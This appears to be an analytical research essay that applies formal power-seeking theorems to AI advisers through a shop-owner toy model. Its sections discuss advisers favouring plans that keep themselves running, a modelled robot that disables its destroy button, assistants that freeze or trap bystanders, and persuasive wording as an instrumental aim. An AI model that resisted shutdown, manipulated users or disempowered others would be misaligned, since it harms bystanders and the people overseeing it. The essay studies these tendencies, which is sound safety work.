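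That loss can be large enough to reverse a majority. Suppose that expansion needs one of two permits, that the council will announce in March which one applies, with equal chances, and that building under the wrong permit gets the shop closed for good. A conditional plan has the owner apply for whichever permit the council names, and all three endings of expansion remain available. A fixed list has to name a permit in advance, so every ending after expansion becomes a coin flip between that ending and closure. If the six endings have independent uniform values, Expand used to beat Stay with probability 3/5. With fixed lists it wins only if the average of $M$, the best of its three values, and $C$, the value of closure, exceeds the better of Stay's two values. The probability of that is

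$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{M + C}{2}\right)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{101}{240},$$

or about 42%. As with the risk of bankruptcy, the symmetry condition fails, so this doesn't contradict the theorem.

Other kinds of chance weaken the result much less. Suppose the street is equally likely to be busy or quiet next year, whatever the owner does, and the objective gives each ending one value for a busy street and another for a quiet one. If all the values are again independent and uniform, staying beats closing with probability 2/3 when the plan is a fixed list and 11/15 when it can depend on the street. So whether the results hold for fixed lists depends on the environment, and one has to check the symmetry condition again using only the lotteries that fixed lists can produce.

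Conditional plans have the opposite problem of being too large. If each month could bring any of ten pieces of news, a plan for one year would have $10^{12}$ branches. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by the blogger Raemon, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that nobody can write out such a plan for a hard task. The planner would have to work out in advance how to interpret every possible experimental result, including results that would force it to rethink the whole subject. Even in chess, replies are hard to predict. A commenter who tallied past games in a well-known opening estimated that Black makes all six expected replies only about 20% of the time.

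Soares concluded that asking a system for such a plan has four possible outcomes. The system can report that it found no plan, or it can run out of time and memory. It can also return a plan that includes building another reasoning system and running it as events unfold, or ask for new observations and recommend one move at a time. He acknowledged that some plans could be much shorter, and that enough fast trial and error might cure cancer without any of this.

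If the owner returns every month, reports the news and makes whatever move the program recommends, the program is choosing all her actions in light of what happens, as an agent would. The exact-execution argument is strongest here, because the program supplies the equivalent of a full policy without having to write it down. But some endings now depend on the program still being available next month, so when advice is given in stages, the best plans can include keeping the adviser running, even if it never acts itself.

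### Power as the ability to adapt

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) treat this ability to respond to events as the core of power. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport. If the bus breaks down, the one with money for a taxi will still catch the flight. The money gives that person power because it lets them change the plan when something unexpected happens.

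They distinguish this "goal robust" power from two other kinds. Resource control, the kind that could threaten people, is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labor. "Goal agnostic" power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, for which they cite Turner and colleagues. The theorems consider many possible objectives in a fixed environment, whereas robustness concerns achieving one fixed objective under varying circumstances. An owner who only wants to keep her small shop trading would gain POWER by expanding, but robustness by having six months' rent in the bank.

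Levinstein and Rushing think that any capable agent with a distant goal will seek robustness, and they describe this as a feature of planning. If so, it should carry over fairly directly to advisers, since they also plan. However, an adviser that can only write fixed lists has much less reason to recommend reserves and flexibility than one that writes conditional plans or can be consulted again. For example, carrying taxi money helps a traveller whose bus breaks down only if the plan has a branch in which they spend it. A traveller who follows a fixed list to take the 9:10 bus and then board the plane will be stuck at the broken-down bus with the money unspent.

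The best way to make a plan robust also depends on what the planner wants and can do. A car helps someone get to work on time only if they can drive. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend years getting rich, and many people would avoid becoming president of the United States even if they could. Even a system that wanted to calculate the digits of π for as long as possible might find it safer to seed the galaxy with hardy microorganisms that do the calculating than to turn everything into computers. Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain agnostic about whether advanced AI would seek control of resources, and they assign a 25% probability to its doing so in a way that threatens humanity's existence. An adviser's plans depend on the abilities of the people who carry them out, which should make the plans somewhat more predictable, because we know more about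 what people can do with money and staff than about what an unfamiliar machine can do.

### Counting objectives and counting plans

Another argument that strong plans tend to seek power sounds so much like the theorems that people may confuse the two. Raemon presents it in a dialogue that paraphrases a real discussion with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He wrote the dialogue to explain a point that hadn't come across in the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

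Wentworth's character starts with a goal such as curing cancer and imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans don't work. Most of those that do involve acquiring resources and having something that pursues goals effectively, because that is a simple and general way to get hard things done. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan needs a lot of extra detail to respect them. In this argument, the problem comes from the search for a plan, before anyone has chosen or done anything, so it also arises when someone asks a system that only answers questions for a plan to cure cancer.

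The theorems are about how many objectives have a best plan that seeks power, whereas Wentworth's argument is about what share of all the plans that work for a single objective seek power.

Neither result implies the other. Expanding is best for more of the shop's objectives than any other choice, but if the goal is to keep trading in the small shop, every plan that achieves it begins with staying there.

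For the other direction, suppose that after expanding, the owner can only end by selling the larger shop. There are now four endings, so expanding is best in a quarter of the assignments and staying is best in half. The owner's goal is to sell the business, large or small. Suppose there is one way to stay and sell, but 99 ways to expand and sell, which differ in builder and wall color. Then 99% of the plans that work involve taking over the unit next door, although expanding isn't best for most objectives.

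The theorems support a conclusion about curing cancer only if there is reason to think that this goal resembles most of the variants produced by permuting which outcomes have which values. Wentworth's argument requires a rule for counting plans, since the 99 renovations could count as 99 plans or as one. Wentworth measures plans by how much information it takes to specify them, which is sensible, but the result depends a lot on the language chosen. The argument also requires a reason to think that the search picks a plan roughly in proportion to these counts. A planner that always returns the highest-scoring plan doesn't draw at random from those that work, and the top-ranked plans may look quite different from the rest.

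The counts matter more if someone hopes to request many plans and keep a good one. A commenter on the dialogue thought the rarity of good plans was not a great obstacle in itself. Picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, and one in ten billion takes about 33, so anyone who can tell good plans from bad could train a system on those judgments and use it to search. Another commenter replied that if judging one plan takes ten hours, judging a hundred million would take about 100,000 years. The first answered that people can compare two bad plans and say which is closer to being good, so training can begin before a good one appears. That works if people can make these comparisons reliably, but Raemon's character doubts that they can always tell which plans are unfriendly.

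### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo replied to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States, and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure for every goal, so it must rely on some fact about curing cancer that isn't true of chess, and no such fact appears in the dialogue.

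Some commenters answered that even chess isn't safe if the planner is powerful enough. One imagined a system that recommends opening the game by asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about an affair, so he loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous with almost any task, but he wanted to know how agent-like the first system that can do each task will be. He expected that machines could beat humans at many intellectual tasks while being much less inclined to pursue goals, because evolution selected humans heavily for pursuing goals in the world. He accepted that this reasoning stops being useful once systems are general enough to take over the world easily without being specialized for it.

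Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should start at a particular level of difficulty and involvement with the real world, and not at half or ten times that level.

The theorems help a little with this because their conclusions always concern a particular set of options. An ordinary chess program searches only over moves on a board, so the Madrid plan isn't among its options, and its best moves can only gain control of things on the board. A plan for curing cancer has to include laboratories, money and patients, and a set of options that broad contains most of the ways of gaining power that people worry about. So the goals on Ngo's list differ in what a plan must be allowed to include as well as in difficulty. This explains why the argument gets stronger along the list, but not where it begins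 to succeed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, has long been an example in this debate. Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, who imagined that an agent told to prove it might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it. As they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*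 (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

This supports Ngo's guess. A system helped solve one of the hardest known problems and Minsky's catastrophe didn't follow, so difficulty alone doesn't make a goal dangerous to pursue with AI. One of Ngo's critics had allowed for this, noting that a planner that already has enough resources for a problem can simply solve it. Alpöge and Claude didn't need to take over anything to get the resources they used.

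The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence about planners working alone, because Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to a report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes his own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An earlier attempt failed but led to progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

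One harmless route to a proof also doesn't refute a claim about most routes. Wentworth's argument is about the share of working plans that are bad for people, and a person who chooses each next step for months isn't sampling from those plans. The example has even less bearing on the theorems, because they are about counts of objectives and this is a single objective.

The proof could also be checked before anyone relied on it, which is not true of most plans. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so probably nobody has read it all, but the checkers could reject a faulty proof before it did any harm. There is no such checker for a plan to cure cancer, and some of the evidence about whether it works, and about its other effects, comes only after people have started to carry it out.

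## Whose power the plan increases

When the shop owner follows the best plan and takes over the unit next door, she can choose among three possible endings for the larger shop. The program can't sell a shop or find a tenant. POWER measures how well somebody could do from a state, so it belongs to whoever chooses what happens from there. Read literally, the theorems therefore imply that good plans tend to empower the person who receives them.

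How much the larger shop is worth to the owner depends on whose objective determines the ending. Suppose each ending is worth a random amount to her, uniform between 0 and 1. If she picks the ending herself, or gives the program her own objective, the larger shop is worth 3/4 to her on average. Now suppose the vendor has given the program an objective unrelated to what she wants, and she keeps following the program. The ending it chooses is worth 1/2 to her on average, the same as closing. The larger shop still has POWER 3/4, but the vendor holds that power for as long as she follows the program.

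### Power that depends on advice

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent would find the optimal policy for any objective. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results. For example, you could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about.

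In their example, someone chooses between going left and going right. On the left, two endings are easy to find. On the right, one ending is easy to find, but two others each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniform values, someone who knows all the actions has POWER 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. Someone who will never find the two hidden actions has only 1/2 on the right, so they have more power on the left.

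An adviser can supply the missing knowledge, which increases the owner's power even if nothing else about her situation changes. But relying on the adviser can also make her power depend on it. A program that calculates her power from all the information it has will recommend going right. If she then loses access to the program before learning about the hidden actions, she can find only one ending, whereas she could have found two by going left.

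### Switching the adviser off

An owner who cancels the program can still trade, sell or find a tenant, whereas an agent that is shut down has no options left. Optimal plans therefore tend to keep the program running only if its continued advice lets the owner reach outcomes she couldn't reach without it.

Suppose she has to decide once and for all whether to keep the program. If she keeps it, she can reach six endings, and if she cancels, she can reach four different ones. Across all the ways of assigning ten distinct values to these ten endings, each ending has the top value equally often, so keeping the program is best in 6 out of 10 assignments. With $m$ endings available if she keeps it and $n$ others if she cancels, the share is

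$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the share is one half and there is no tendency either way.

This calculation treats "sold the shop with the program running" and "sold the shop without it" as different endings with unrelated values. Most owners presumably care about the sale and see the program as a means to it. In that case there are only six endings, and she can reach four of them without help. If the program is free, keeping it is strictly better only when one of the two endings that require advice has the highest value, which happens in one third of the assignments. In the other two thirds, keeping it makes no difference.

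If the program charges a fee smaller than the difference between any two endings, cancelling becomes best in two thirds of the assignments, so the best plan for most objectives is to switch the adviser off. The theorem about agents doesn't carry over here because an agent usually can't get the same result for less by being shut down.

The two extra endings also have to depend on advice the owner doesn't have yet. If the program can write everything down in advance, she can cancel and keep the printout. If she would stop following the printout once the program was gone, an objective could favor keeping the program for that reason alone. Continued advice adds endings when the right move depends on news that hasn't arrived or on problems nobody has solved yet. If she can always subscribe again, cancelling isn't a terminal state, so the argument about shutdown doesn't apply.

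An adviser can also make itself less necessary by teaching. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, includes questions where the assistant should guide a simulated student without giving away the answer. The paper connects learning with Turner's notion of power, since learning makes a person better able to shape the future. If the program teaches the owner to reach as many endings without it as with it, the tendency to keep it running disappears.

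### When the adviser doesn't know what the owner wants

Unlike the planner in the theorems, an adviser may have the single objective of getting the owner whatever she turns out to want, without knowing what that is. Suppose she will find out next year how much she values each ending, and will then choose for herself. Until then, the adviser should score each choice by

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\left[\max_{e \in E} u(e)\right],$$

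where $E$ is the set of endings that the choice leaves available, $u$ is what the owner might want, and $b$ is the adviser's beliefs about $u$.

This is essentially the formula for POWER, with the adviser's beliefs in place of the distribution over objectives. If the beliefs are uniform and independent, each choice's score is the POWER of the shop it leads to, and expanding is now the best recommendation. The adviser's one objective requires keeping her options open, so there is no need to count how many objectives would favor doing so.

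The result holds only if the adviser is uncertain now and the owner chooses later. If the adviser already knows that the owner wants to keep the small shop trading, the larger shop's extra endings add nothing. If the adviser is uncertain but has to fix the ending today, every ending has an expected value of 1/2, and having more of them doesn't help.

The recommendation also depends on what the adviser believes. Expanding scores 3/4 and staying scores 2/3, so the adviser should recommend staying if it thinks the owner's fondness for the small shop adds more than 1/12 to the value of each small-shop ending. Its beliefs wouldn't matter if expanding kept all the small-shop endings available and added new ones at no cost, because the owner could then do at least as well by expanding as by staying, whatever she turned out to want.

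That assumes she is good at choosing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for a robot that has no beliefs about what people want. Their measure of a person's power starts with the probability that the person would achieve each possible goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. With the setting they favor, the measure squares these numbers, adds the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reliably choose among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The owner has 0 bits after closing, 1 after staying and about 1.6 after expanding.

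Because the measure accounts for human mistakes, adding options eventually lowers it, as the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular one of the others, then with the same setting, the best menu for them has 19 options, and they pick the right one slightly more than half the time. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot does best to ask for confirmation once before it does anything irreversible.

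Heitzig and Potham also ask whether such a robot would let people switch it off. In their model, the robot's help increases the person's power, and the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or its help makes too much difference. An adviser with the same objective has no buttons to disable, but it would tend to rank plans that keep it available above plans that delete it. As with the owner's subscription, this ranking comes from what its help adds, but here it follows from a single objective rather than holding for a majority of objectives.

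The paper also mentions that the robot could, without aiming to, gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it might do research and report all its findings, some of which only it can understand. This could happen just as easily with an adviser, since reporting findings is all it does.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea directly to systems that produce text. It describes a way to train a language model to help a person write without guessing what the person is trying to achieve. The training uses the longest continuation to which another language model assigns a high enough probability. The assistant learns to fill in routine parts, such as standard code, and to stop when a real decision has to be made, so the person can concentrate on the design. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper limit on a continuation's empowerment,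 meaning influence over what happens next.

But empowerment can be a poor guide to what people are able to achieve. If one program lets the owner paint the shop any of a thousand colors and another lets her bring about any of the three endings of the larger shop, the first gives her about 10 bits of empowerment and the second about 1.6, even if she could never care about the color. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their simulations of small random environments, empowerment was correlated with measures based on people's goals, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. POWER avoids the problem only if the distribution over objectives leaves out things like wall color.

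### Power in constant-sum games

The effects of a plan on other people are harder to derive, and Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture about them. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, proved a related result about games whose rewards always add up to the same total $c$. Each player has a goal, which can be random, and a strategy for pursuing it. A player's POWER is the best expected reward they could get by changing only their own action, averaged over the goals they might have:

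$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right].$$

Here $t_i$ is player $i$'s goal, $a_i$ is an action, $\sigma_{-i}$ is what the other players do, and $f_i$ is the expected reward.

The theorem is that the players' POWERs add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This is because each player could get at least what they do get, and the rewards they do get add up to $c$. Any excess over $c$ comes from opportunities that some player is missing. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each would beat the other by playing well.

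Suppose the owner and the baker both want the empty unit, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Each can phone the landlord today or wait a week. The landlord gives the unit to the first caller and tosses a coin if they call on the same day. If both plan to wait, either could get the unit for certain by phoning today instead, so each has POWER 1 and the total is 2. If both plan to phone today, each has an even chance of getting the unit and would get nothing by waiting, so each has POWER 1/2 and the total is 1.

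Now suppose the baker is going to wait, and a program advises the owner to phone today. Her POWER stays at 1, because she could already have phoned without the advice. The baker's falls from 1 to 1/2, because the most the baker can now do is phone today too and hope to win the toss. By this definition, good advice in a contest disempowers the recipient's rival without empowering the recipient. Stavrianos's explanation is that as one player improves, the others lose the power to exploit that player's mistakes.

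A higher total isn't necessarily better for anyone, since each has the same even chance of getting the unit when both wait as when both phone at once. Most dealings on a shopping street also aren't constant-sum games, because a larger shop may bring the baker more customers. Stavrianos suspected that if all players have the same rewards, everyone can have as much POWER as in their own best case, but left games between constant-sum and identical rewards for later work.

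### Human and AI power in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated some of those situations. They put two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 cells. The human agent first learned an optimal policy for each of many randomly chosen reward functions, with the rest of the environment fixed. The AI agent then learned the best response to each of those policies, using random reward functions unrelated to the human's. The human never adjusted to the AI, because Harris and Suo assumed that AI learns much faster than people do.

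Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER, the future reward it could expect on average, for every combination of positions. They then correlated the two agents' POWERs across these combinations. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
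| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. For instance, in the short-horizon version where the agents could share a cell, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor, but 0.653 when the AI was at a junction with more ways to go.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell let one block the other. This slightly reduced the conflict at short horizons, because both agents lost options by standing next to each other, but increased it at long horizons. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly suddenly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

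If the owner follows a plan exactly, she and the program together are in the AI's position and the baker is in the human's. Taking the last empty unit on the street is then a bit like blocking the corridor. The comparison is loose, partly because of how the experiment sets up the rewards. Each combination of positions has its own random reward, so both agents care where the other is standing, even when neither can get in the other's way. Some of the negative correlation probably comes from this. A baker who doesn't mind who the neighbours are would have less to lose from the owner's choices. The results also describe what different positions are worth to each agent, not how often an optimal AI would trap the human.

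How closely the goals match also matters a great deal. If two agents always receive the same rewards at the same time, their POWERs under this definition are equal in every position, so neither can gain at the other's expense. This might be true of the owner and a program with exactly her objective, but it would not protect the baker.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues ran grid-world experiments comparing two ways of helping a user while a bystander was present. Some assistants tried to infer the user's goal and act on it, while others maximized the user's empowerment without considering any particular goal. The experiments covered four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts for each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up less empowered than with an assistant that acted randomly.

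| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference to the two weaker kinds of assistant, but a large one to the two stronger kinds. Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the last row. An assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal may treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze the bystander to prevent it. An assistant pursuing the user's empowerment has less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. If this is right, an assistant that keeps its user's options open can be safer for other people than one that pursues what the user seems to want. But the empowerment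 objective still led to the bystander being disempowered in more than a quarter of the layouts.

Some of the harm required no interference. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. In another layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

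The paper also proves that an assistant disempowers a bystander if, compared with the reference assistant, it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the bystander's losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, since it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose such actions. But it shows that the opportunity to harm a bystander isn't enough to cause disempowerment. In a shop, a plan that squeezes out the baker may be available but not be the best one for the owner's objective.

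A program that only gives advice would have to get its user to do the freezing. It could more easily leave someone trapped, because its plan only has to omit the step that would have helped them, and the user may never notice the omission.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective, with the same weight as the user's. They tested this on 110 layouts. The original empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it. But the user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to choose the weights, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

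Heitzig and Potham's objective goes further in protecting people who have little power. It adds up $2^{-\xi I}$ over everyone, where $I$ is a person's power in bits and $\xi$ controls how much inequality matters, and a lower total is better. Take $\xi = 1$, and suppose the baker can either rent the empty unit or keep the present premises. If the owner stays small, both have 1 bit of power, and the total is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If she expands, she has three endings to choose from but the baker has only one, so the total rises to $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$. An adviser with this objective would recommend staying small however many endings the larger shop offered her, because the baker's term alone would already equal the total for staying small.

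## When people may decline or alter the plan

The counts so far assume that the owner carries out whatever plan she receives. She might instead read it and go on trading as before, or take over the unit next door but ignore the advice to let half of it. We can model this by treating each message as the adviser's action and placing the owner between the message and the shop. If the adviser sends message $m$ when the shop is in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

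$$T_h(s' \mid s, m) = \sum_a h(a \mid s, m)\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $h(a \mid s, m)$ is the probability that the owner takes action $a$ after reading $m$, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$.

If the owner's response depends only on the current state and the latest message, then the states, the messages and $T_h$ form an MDP. The power-seeking theorems apply to it unchanged, with messages in place of actions. But the symmetry condition now has to hold for $T_h$, so whether it holds depends on the owner's habits as well as on the shop.

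Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, model advice in the same way. Their example is a driver-assistance system that suggests an acceleration to a driver, who may choose a different one. They point out that how well a recommendation performs depends on both how often people follow it and what they do when they ignore it.

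With some owners, the best message may recommend a plan they would never follow. Suppose the owner scales all advice down by one step, so she stays small when the program tells her to expand and closes when it tells her to stay small. If the expansion plan ended in a sale, she sells the small shop, and otherwise she keeps trading. "Expand" is then the best message whenever either small-shop ending is worth more than closing, which is true in 480 of the 720 assignments, even though she never expands.

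A simpler owner either follows the plan or does what she would have done without it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this kind of response. They write the policy that a person ends up following as

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\, \pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the person's existing one, and $\theta$ is the compliance, meaning the probability of following the advice. They prove that finding the best recommendation amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with adjusted transition probabilities and rewards.

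### Equal compliance with every plan

Suppose the owner follows any plan with the same probability $t$, and otherwise keeps trading in the small shop. Call this default $d$. If $r$ gives the value of each ending, recommending a plan that leads to ending $x$ is worth

$$t\, r(x) + (1-t)\, r(d).$$

The second term is the same for every plan, and multiplying the values by a positive $t$ doesn't change their order. So the ranking is the same for an owner who follows one plan in a hundred as for one who follows them all. Expanding is still the best recommendation in 360 assignments, staying in 240 and closing in 120.

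Theorem 6.13 can't establish this, even though its conclusion is true. The theorem requires that the long-run patterns it compares share no states with the other undominated patterns, but every plan now has some chance of ending in $d$, so the patterns share that state. The version for outcome lotteries does cover expanding against closing, because swapping "closed" with "run the larger shop" turns the lottery for closing into one of the lotteries for expanding and leaves the menu the same. It doesn't cover Expand against Stay. A recommendation to keep trading leads to that outcome for certain, while no recommendation to expand leads to any outcome for certain, so no swap can match them. The symmetry condition is sufficient for the result but not necessary.

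Only the effect on the world shrinks. The best plan improves on the default by $t\,(r(x) - r(d))$. If $t$ is 1/10, the owner actually expands in 5% of the assignments on average, instead of 50%.

All this assumes that she makes one decision about the whole plan. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the person decides again at every step, which can change the ranking even when they are equally likely to comply at each one. In one example, existing practice is worth 0.5 and the recommended policy is worth 0.55 if the person follows it completely. If they follow each step only half the time, the result is worth 0.275, because the advice leads through a state they would normally avoid, and their usual choice there is a bad one. A medical equivalent would be a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing.

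The owner has never run a larger shop either. Suppose she receives a fixed list of steps and follows each with probability $t$. If she doesn't expand, she keeps trading. If she does expand but then departs from the list, she lets half the shop to a tenant. Let the six endings have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the best of the three values after expansion and $B$ the value of letting half to a tenant. Expanding is the best recommendation when $tM + (1-t)B$ exceeds the values of all three endings that don't involve expansion, which has probability

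$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1 + t + t^2 + t^3}{12}.$$

The probability that expanding is the best recommendation is 1/2 for an owner who follows every step, but only 31/96, or 32%, for one who follows half of them. For the second owner, staying is the best recommendation 45% of the time. As $t$ approaches 0, the probability for expanding falls to 1/4, because the owner can reach the larger shop but almost never does what the plan intended there.

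Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that every MDP has a compliance threshold below 1, above which the ordinary optimal policy is still the best recommendation. An assignment of values to the shop's endings has only 720 variants, so when compliance is above the highest of their thresholds, the counts are the same as for an agent. The thresholds depend on the person's habits. In the paper's simplified medical example, the threshold is 0.20 if the doctor's habit is to prescribe a high dose to everyone, and 0.82 if it is to prescribe a low one. Other examples have thresholds arbitrarily close to 1.

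### Reluctance to expand

People are probably more likely to follow advice that resembles what they already do, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note in discussing drug doses. An owner might accept any plan for the small shop, even closing it, but hesitate to lease the unit next door.

Suppose she follows plans to expand with probability $c$ and all other plans for certain. If she rejects a plan to expand, she keeps trading. She again decides once about the whole plan, and the six values are again independent and uniform. Let $D$ be the value of keeping trading, $K$ the value of closing, and $S$ the value of selling the small shop. Recommending the best expansion plan is worth $cM + (1-c)D$. This exceeds $D$ only if $M$ does, and it must also exceed $K$ and $S$. Each of those is below any given number between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that number. Since $M$ has density $3m^2$, expanding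 is the best recommendation with probability

$$\int_0^1 3m^2 \int_0^m \bigl(cm + (1-c)x\bigr)^2\, dx\, dm = \frac{1 + c + c^2}{6}.$$

Keeping trading is best with probability 1/6 whatever $c$ is. Closing and selling the small shop split the remainder equally.

| Compliance with plans to expand | Expand is best | Stay is best | Close is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| $c = 1/2$ | 29% | 44% | 27% |
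| $c = 1/3$ | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| $c$ approaching 0 | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Staying overtakes expanding when $c$ falls below about 0.76, and closing overtakes expanding when $c$ falls below about 0.46. At $c = 1/3$, the exact probability for expanding is 13/54. Unequal compliance can therefore reverse the ordering that the theorems give for an agent, including its ranking of shutdown. The recommendation to close has a certain result, while every recommendation to expand has an uncertain one. The theorems don't apply because Expand no longer contains a copy of Close.

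Expanding keeps its 1/6 for small $c$ because the program loses nothing by recommending it to an owner who will almost certainly refuse, provided that keeping trading is better than closing or selling and one of the larger-shop endings is better still. If she is certain to refuse, the recommendation has the same effect as advising her to keep trading, so it can tie for best but can't be strictly better than every other recommendation.

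These percentages average over the sizes of the values as well as their order. If the values are the numbers from 1 to 6, expanding stays best in all 360 of its assignments as long as $c$ is above 4/5. Below that, expanding first stops being best in the assignments where "sell to a neighbour" or "closed" is worth 5 and keeping trading is worth 1, because a refusal then loses a lot of value and the alternative is nearly as good as expanding.

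For an agent, the tendency gets stronger as the number of endings grows. Reluctance limits this. If expansion leads to $n$ endings instead of three, it is the best recommendation with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+3} \cdot \frac{1 + c + c^2}{3}.$$

With 500 endings, this is 99% if the owner follows every plan but 48% if $c = 1/3$, and adding more endings could not raise the second figure above 13/27. The limit depends on the values being bounded. If a few endings could be worth thousands of times as much as the rest, even a small chance of reaching one could outweigh everything else.

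Refusing particular plans has much less effect than being reluctant about all of them. Suppose the owner would reject any plan that led to 400 of those 500 endings but would follow every other plan. That leaves 100 endings she could reach by expanding and three others, so expanding is still best with probability 100/103. A person who checks each plan for specific faults may end up with a power-seeking plan that has none of them.

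Nor does reluctance always work against power-seeking. Many owners would find it hardest to accept advice to close. If the owner follows a plan to close with probability $c$ and every other plan for certain, closing is the best recommendation with probability

$$\frac{1 + c + c^2 + c^3 + c^4}{30}.$$

At $c = 1/2$ this is about 6%, compared with 17% when she accepts all advice, so her refusals strengthen the tendency to keep the business open. Whether human review weakens the theorems' conclusions depends on which plans people resist and what they do instead.

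### When the wording affects compliance

Compliance also depends on how the program presents a plan. Suppose each plan comes in two versions, a plain one that the owner follows half the time and a persuasive one that she follows nine times in ten. If $p$ is the probability that she follows the plan, its value is

$$p\, r(x) + (1-p)\, r(d).$$

Raising $p$ increases the plan's score whenever $r(x)$ is greater than $r(d)$. In 600 of the 720 assignments, some ending is better than continuing to trade, so the persuasive version of the best plan scores strictly higher. In the other 120, the best plan is what she would have done anyway, so the wording makes no difference.

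So the persuasive version is strictly better for 5/6 of the assignments and worse for none. This majority is larger than the one for expanding, and it includes assignments in which the best plan is to close. With $n$ equally likely endings, the share would be $(n-1)/n$. Persuading the reader is a convergent instrumental aim in Bostrom's sense, since it helps with nearly any objective. This aim arises only when somebody else carries out the plan.

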